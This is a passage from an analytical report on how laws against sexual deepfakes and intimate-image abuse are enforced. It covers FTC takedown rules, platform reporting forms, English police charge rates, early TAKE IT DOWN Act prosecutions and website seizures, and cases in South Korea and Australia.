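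The FTC advises companies to accept requests directly from the photo or video and to make it easy for people without an account to submit one. Each request should have an identifying number, and the company should tell the person whether it removed the image and, if not, why. Victims do not have to report every copy, but Orrick points out that nobody has yet settled what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find the others.

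Meta's reporting forms ask users to choose a category. When the Board ruled on the Instagram video in June, Meta's specialised form was open only to residents of Texas and Florida, though the company was extending it to the whole country. The form offered two choices, "intimate imagery" and "deepfake intimate imagery". Users elsewhere had to use the ordinary reporting tools, which had no separate category for sexual impersonation. Meta says it is assessing whether to add one. Experts told the Board that choosing between general headings such as nudity and harassment often leads to inconsistent results.

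Choosing the wrong category on the form should not excuse a company that misses the 48-hour deadline, because the company created the categories. The Act also reduces the friend's difficulty by accepting requests from a person the victim has authorised, but a friend who acts without telling her cannot sign for her.

### Reports that fit no category

The federal duty applies only to intimate images. If a report concerns something else, the company can apply its own rules, and those may not cover it either.

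| What the victim reports | Federal 48-hour duty | Meta's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing fake nude of a colleague | Covered | Covered |
| A fake of her in underwear, in a private room | Not covered, unless it shows sexual conduct | Covered if she reports it herself |
| A fake of her in a bikini on a beach | Not covered | Probably not covered, unless the pose is sexual |
| A fake of her making a fool of herself at work | Not covered | Not covered on Meta's reading, though the Board wants it to be |
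| A fake of a councillor making an offensive speech | Not covered | A label at most, unless the speech breaks another rule |

X's restriction on bikini pictures does not fill the third row, because it limits what Grok will make but not what users can upload from other tools.

In practice, the company may never decide whether a post meets its definition. Nobody at Meta reviewed the reports about the councillor or the woman on Instagram until the Board asked. Friends or other users were willing to appeal to the Board in both cases, but it can review only a small fraction of the posts that people complain about.

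Published removal totals would not show the size of this problem. The users who reported the Instagram video called it pornography, so a tally by category would count it as a complaint about lawful adult pornography. Adding a category for sexual impersonation would fix that error, but the count would still leave out victims who never found the post. It would also depend on whether the company counts reports, posts or copies of one image. Labels are no easier for outsiders to count. In the councillor's case, the Board's majority asked Meta for more data on when it applies them, and a minority thought it applies few.

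## What the enforcement records show

Police records, like a platform's removal totals, leave out victims who never found the picture or never reported it. After a report, the police must find a suspect, prosecutors must decide whether to charge, and a court must convict. A narrow definition can end a case at most of these steps, but so can other factors.

| Step | How a definition can end the case | What else can end it |
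|---|---|---|
| Incident to report | An officer tells the victim that no crime took place | The victim doesn't know about the picture, or is ashamed or afraid |
| Report to suspect | It rarely matters here | Anonymous accounts, foreign hosts, too few trained officers |
| Suspect to charge | An element is missing or hard to prove | The victim withdraws, or the suspect is abroad or a child |
| Charge to conviction | The court reads an element narrowly | A witness withdraws, or the constitution protects the conduct |

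Finding a suspect depends least on the wording of the law. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), Kolina Koltai of the investigative journalism group Bellingcat describes an overwhelming amount of material and says that without the suspect's device or browsing history, it is extremely difficult to learn which service made a picture. Sites also buy several web addresses so they can stay online if they lose one.

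A legal definition and a lack of evidence together can stop a case. In England it is an offence to create an intimate fake of an adult but not to possess one, so a man with a fake of his colleague on his laptop can say he downloaded it. Some developers embed a hidden signal, called a watermark, in the pictures their models make. According to Mai and colleagues, watermarks could help investigators tell makers from downloaders, but studies have reached different conclusions about whether further training of a model removes its watermark.

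### England and Wales, per thousand offences

Refuge's records for January 2019 to July 2022 show that roughly 40 of every 1,000 recorded cases of the 2015 offence led to a charge or summons, 220 ended because of "evidential difficulties", and 350 had a suspect but no victim able or willing to support a prosecution. The other 390 ended differently or were still open. Some of the 220 may have failed because an element of the offence was missing, and some of the 350 because victims had no automatic anonymity. The wording and classification of the offence could therefore account for anywhere from almost none to more than half of the failed cases.

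Refuge has since asked all 43 police forces for newer figures. Twenty-seven replied, and 25 gave outcomes. They recorded 21,905 offences between July 2021 and February 2026, of which 1,047 (4.8%, or about 19 a month) led to a charge or summons, according to Police Professional.

Police Professional also reports that nobody was charged in 56% of the cases with an identified suspect. The 56% is more likely to be a share of all recorded offences, which would mean that the police usually identify a suspect and that most cases fail after that. If it were a share of only the cases with a suspect, the 1,047 charges would be the other 44%, and the police would have identified a suspect in only about 2,400 cases, or 11% of the total, compared with at least 39% in the older records.

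The charging rate has fallen since Parliament removed the motive requirement in 2024, but the rate is a poor test of a definition because it can fall even when more cases go to court. For example, if the police record 1,000 offences and 58 lead to a charge, the rate is 5.8%. If a wider law then brings in 500 more reports and ten more charges, the rate falls to 4.5%.

Recorded offences have risen, but the rise is also hard to interpret. End Violence Against Women's *Latest data shows image based abuse and cyberflashing are behind increase* (2025) reports that, in official statistics for the year to March 2025, statisticians attributed about 13,000 additional sexual offences to two new categories: sharing or threatening to share intimate images, and sending pictures of genitals. Some of the rise is probably reclassification, because the 2015 offence did not count as a sexual offence.

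These figures also do not separate fake images from real ones. The 2024 offences allowed prosecutors to prosecute people for sharing "manipulated or computerised images" for the first time, according to guidance from the CPS, the prosecution service for England and Wales. But Refuge's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* puts altered and real images in one category. A disclosure from West Midlands Police uses a category that includes deepfakes even for the years before 2024, when the offence excluded most of them.

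Only partial conviction figures are available. For example, the CPS answered one request with convictions and prison sentences for West Yorkshire cases only. Dividing such totals by the number of police reports would not give a reliable conviction rate, because one defendant may account for many offences and a trial may come years after the report.

### The first TAKE IT DOWN Act conviction

In January 2025 a woman told police in Hilliard, Ohio, that she and her mother were receiving threats and nude pictures from unknown numbers. Some of the pictures were real, and others were AI fakes that showed her having sex with various men, including her father. James Strahler, a man she had dated, had sent the pictures. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* recounts that he was also texting her sympathy at the time and offering to keep his phone on for her.

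The police questioned Strahler two days after a woman's report, and he admitted what she had reported. They charged him with a minor local offence, and he left jail under an order not to contact her. In April her co-workers began receiving the images. A search of his phone showed he was targeting two other women. After two more victims called in June, local officers contacted federal investigators, who arrested him that month, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026).

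Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes, which may help explain the light local charges. But Strahler had also threatened to rape the woman, and prosecuting a threat does not require a legal definition of a deepfake. The police identified him almost at once but did not stop him for five months.

On 7 April 2026 he pleaded guilty to four federal counts. They broadly correspond to different parts of what he did, as US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* and Beck describe it:

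| Charge | Conduct |
|---|---|
| Cyberstalking, two counts | Threats, calls and nude images, real and fake, in a campaign against at least six women |
| Producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse | Videos that put the faces of local boys onto other bodies in sex acts |
| Publication of digital forgeries | AI fakes of an adult that he put online |

The digital forgery offence did not exist until 19 May 2025, so it could apply only to the last weeks of a campaign that had begun in December. It also requires publication through an online service. Prosecutors needed a cyberstalking charge to cover the earlier months and the voicemails.

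On 8 September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison, as Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The maximum for a digital forgery of an adult is two years, so at least 13 of the 15 years come from the other charges. Headlines that presented this as a sentence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act overstated the new offence's role.

The plea also meant that no court had to apply the realism test. Beck writes that the first victim could tell some of the images were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body was not like hers. A defendant who went to trial could argue that a reasonable person would notice the same things.

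### Later federal cases and seized websites

On 20 May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against two more men, Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, Shannon published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and Hernandez published about 113 albums showing about 50. Most of Shannon's alleged victims were famous, while Hernandez's also included people he knew. Beck adds that the FBI identified Shannon by matching his profile picture on the site to driver's licence records, so his own photo made him unusually easy to identify.

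Both men are presumed innocent, and their cases could test elements of the offense that Strahler's plea did not. Hernandez's albums allegedly contain ordinary pictures that turn into sexual ones. His lawyers could argue that anyone who watches a clothed photograph change into a nude knows it is fake, so the item "viewed as a whole" is distinguishable from a real one. Prosecutors could reply that they are relying on the final image. When the victims are celebrities, prosecutors will also have to prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, which is easier when the victim knows about the pictures and is willing to testify.

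Beck doubts that the Act will work as well against a single fake by an ex-boyfriend or classmate as it does against prolific offenders. The three cases fit that concern, since Strahler had at least six adult victims and the other two men allegedly had dozens each.

Authorities can also seize websites, even when the operators live abroad. In June the US government took over CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com in the first domain seizure under the Act. The Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes hundreds of thousands of fakes of politicians, athletes, journalists and others. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France under an international convention on cybercrime. French police then arrested a man in Nice on French charges.

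To seize the domains, prosecutors only had to show a judge probable cause to believe that someone was using them to violate the Act. To convict a particular person, they would have had to prove every element of the offense beyond reasonable doubt. A seizure is therefore easier to get, but the sites' operators can move to another address.

In September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 more sites with fakes of about 1,200 people. He relied on New York's own 2023 law and said his office could act against any site "accessible from Manhattan", according to Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). The state offence uses the word "digitization" instead of the popular term "deepfake".

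The US Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) describes sites that sold hacked sexual pictures of young women and girls. French police arrested the suspected administrator. The October announcement does not mention the TAKE IT DOWN Act, although the Act covers real images as well as AI-generated ones. Counting only cases that prosecutors publicise under the Act's name will miss operations like this one.

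### Charges under older laws

Prosecutors often do not need a law on deepfakes. A New York man accused of harassing a Georgia college student with AI-generated nudes is charged with cyberstalking, according to WDEF's *New York man accused of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes* (2026). Cyberstalking concerns a pattern of harassment, so prosecutors do not have to show that the nudes were convincing.

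Older laws also allow much longer sentences for images of children. The US Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* reports that Austin Pittman used AI to turn pictures of real children into abuse images and also distributed unaltered ones. He admitted two child pornography offences. The department's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026) reports that a man in Utah received five years after police found digitally altered images on his phone. A count of prosecutions under new deepfake laws would not include either case.

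It is hard to find state cases that clearly failed because an element of the offence was missing, partly because prosecutors seldom explain publicly why they did not charge someone. The nearest example is the New Hampshire robocall trial, where the defence argued that Biden was not legally a candidate, but the jury gave no reasons for its verdict.

A federal case from August 2026 failed in part for a different reason. Congress's definition was broad enough to cover the images, but an appeals panel ruled that the First Amendment protects the possession at home of AI-generated child abuse images that depict no real child. According to Cole's report on Strahler, prosecutors lost the possession charge against a software engineer, who still faces charges of producing and distributing such material.

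### The FTC and the 48-hour rule

The FTC sent reminders to 15 large companies before it began enforcing the platform duty on 19 May 2026. That day, it opened a website where people can report a platform that ignored a valid request or offers no way to make one (FTC, 2026). A company can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, so 100 ignored requests could cost it more than $5 million if each counted as one violation.

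A day later the FTC warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the Act because they had no process for victims to request removal. An operator could meet this duty by adding a request form and responding on time, and still sell the tool. A site that only returns a picture to the customer who ordered it could also argue that it is not a forum for users' content, although the Act covers sites that regularly make non-consensual intimate images available too.

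Orrick noted in June that the warnings stopped short of a formal finding. In late September, the FTC was still urging victims to report platforms in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it appears not to have sued or fined any company under the Act by then. Four months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the apparent lack of cases is little evidence about the wording of the duty. A letter can also persuade a company to remove pictures without leading to a case that researchers could count.

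### South Korea and Australia

South Korea's National Police Agency recorded 180 sexual deepfake cases in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. Officers caught 682 suspects in 2024, about 80% of them teenagers. The rise accelerated in August, when journalists exposed Telegram groups that traded fakes of students and teachers, and police began a seven-month crackdown. Legislators did not widen the legal definition of the offence until October, so publicity and police effort explain much of the increase.

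The number of suspects is not a success rate, because one person may be responsible for several cases and some cases involve several people. South Korea does not criminally punish children under 14, even when their conduct clearly meets the definition. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, an American lawyer, told Michigan Public that the victims and offenders in most of his deepfake cases were 14 to 16 years old.

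Australia's best-known case ended in a civil penalty, not a criminal conviction. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500, plus costs, for posting fake intimate images of prominent Australian women. The online safety regulator, eSafety, had brought the case under the Online Safety Act 2021, which does not mention deepfakes but covers an image that "depicts, or appears to depict" a person in an intimate way.

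Rotondo was living abroad when eSafety first told him to remove the pictures, and he replied that the notice meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident. He later travelled to Australia, where the courts could enforce their orders against him. The definition had always covered the images, but it was of little use to the women while he was abroad.

### Does the word cause the gap?

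If popular words cause definitional gaps, laws that use "deepfake" should have gaps that other laws don't have. The table compares eight laws described in earlier sections.

| Law | "Deep fake" in the definition | Fake must be convincing | AI required | Motive or harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, since September 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minnesota, intimate images | Yes | Yes | No | No |
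| EU AI Act, labelling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, adults | No, only in the title | Yes | No | Yes |
| Italy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Georgia | No | No | No | Yes |
| England, basic sharing offence | No | Must look like a photograph | No | No |
| South Korea | No | No | No | No |

All three laws that use the word "deepfake" require a convincing fake, and only two of the other five, the American federal law and Italy's, clearly do. This fits the idea that the word makes drafters think of something that fools people. But those two laws are exceptions, as is Texas, which used the word in 2023 with no realism test.

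Motive and harm follow the opposite pattern. None of the three laws that use "deepfake" requires them, while three of the five that omit it do, so omitting the word does not make a law broader. Meneses found that several well-known deepfake laws omit it, but the omission alone does not show what they cover. Eight laws chosen as examples are far too few to support a statistical conclusion, particularly since drafters copy from one another.

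The history of individual laws is better evidence than the comparison. Texas limited its 2023 offence to video, probably in part because people usually take "deepfake" to mean video. Legislators removed that limit in 2025 but kept the word. Hawaii's "revenge or retribution" clause probably also reflects a popular term, though the law offers intent to harm as a broader alternative.

Oklahoma's history suggests the opposite, because the draft that used "catfishing" was much broader than the law that dropped the word. In England, Parliament excluded most fakes in 2015, two years before anyone coined "deepfake", so the word cannot have caused the gap.

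Free-speech protections explain several of these limits better than vocabulary does, since requirements of intent, harm or realism help to protect satire. Judges can also cut back a broad law, as the August ruling on possession shows, and drafters who expect that will write a narrower one. This explanation applies mainly to the United States. In England, free-speech law did not stop Parliament from removing the motive requirement from the basic offence.

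Legislative compromise is harder to document, because the final text rarely records who asked for what. Beck reports that Senator Cory Booker delayed the TAKE IT DOWN bill over vague language and criminal penalties he thought might be too broad. Objections like that push sponsors to add elements that must be proved, whatever the bill is called. Legislators can also give a bill a memorable title and settle the narrower text in negotiation.

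Strict reading of criminal law explains why a gap in a definition lasts until legislators amend it, as they did in Texas, but not why the gap arose. Courts have more freedom with civil claims, but they cannot award damages to a victim who cannot find the person responsible.

The words people use for these pictures may matter more before a lawyer looks at the case. Faranda-Diedrich says officers and the public sometimes think the pictures are like Photoshop and assume anyone can spot the fake. He wants schools to call fake nudes of pupils "child pornography" because, he says, any administrator who heard that phrase would call the police. This is one lawyer's experience, and his term may be legally wrong for some pictures, but a label that leads a school to report the harm can change a case before any definition applies.

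### What nobody records

Legal definitions have excluded real cases, most clearly fakes in England before 2024 and still pictures in Texas before September 2025. Among the cases that police record, however, far more have failed because victims withdrew or the offence was hard to prove than have been traced to a definition. The available figures don't show that a popular name makes an enforcement gap larger. Fichtner and Strader asked for more enforcement capacity as well as consistent definitions, but their total of 89 state laws counts statutes, not prosecutions.

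If an officer turns a victim away because the picture shows a bikini, the case may never appear in crime figures, so the records are weakest for the harms that a legal definition misses. English outcome codes cover cases such as an unidentified suspect or a victim who does not support a prosecution, but the code "evidential difficulties" does not specify whether the missing evidence concerned motive, consent, realism or the sender's name. Police forces could provide much of the missing information by recording whether each image was fake and, when a case fails, which element of the offence they could not prove.
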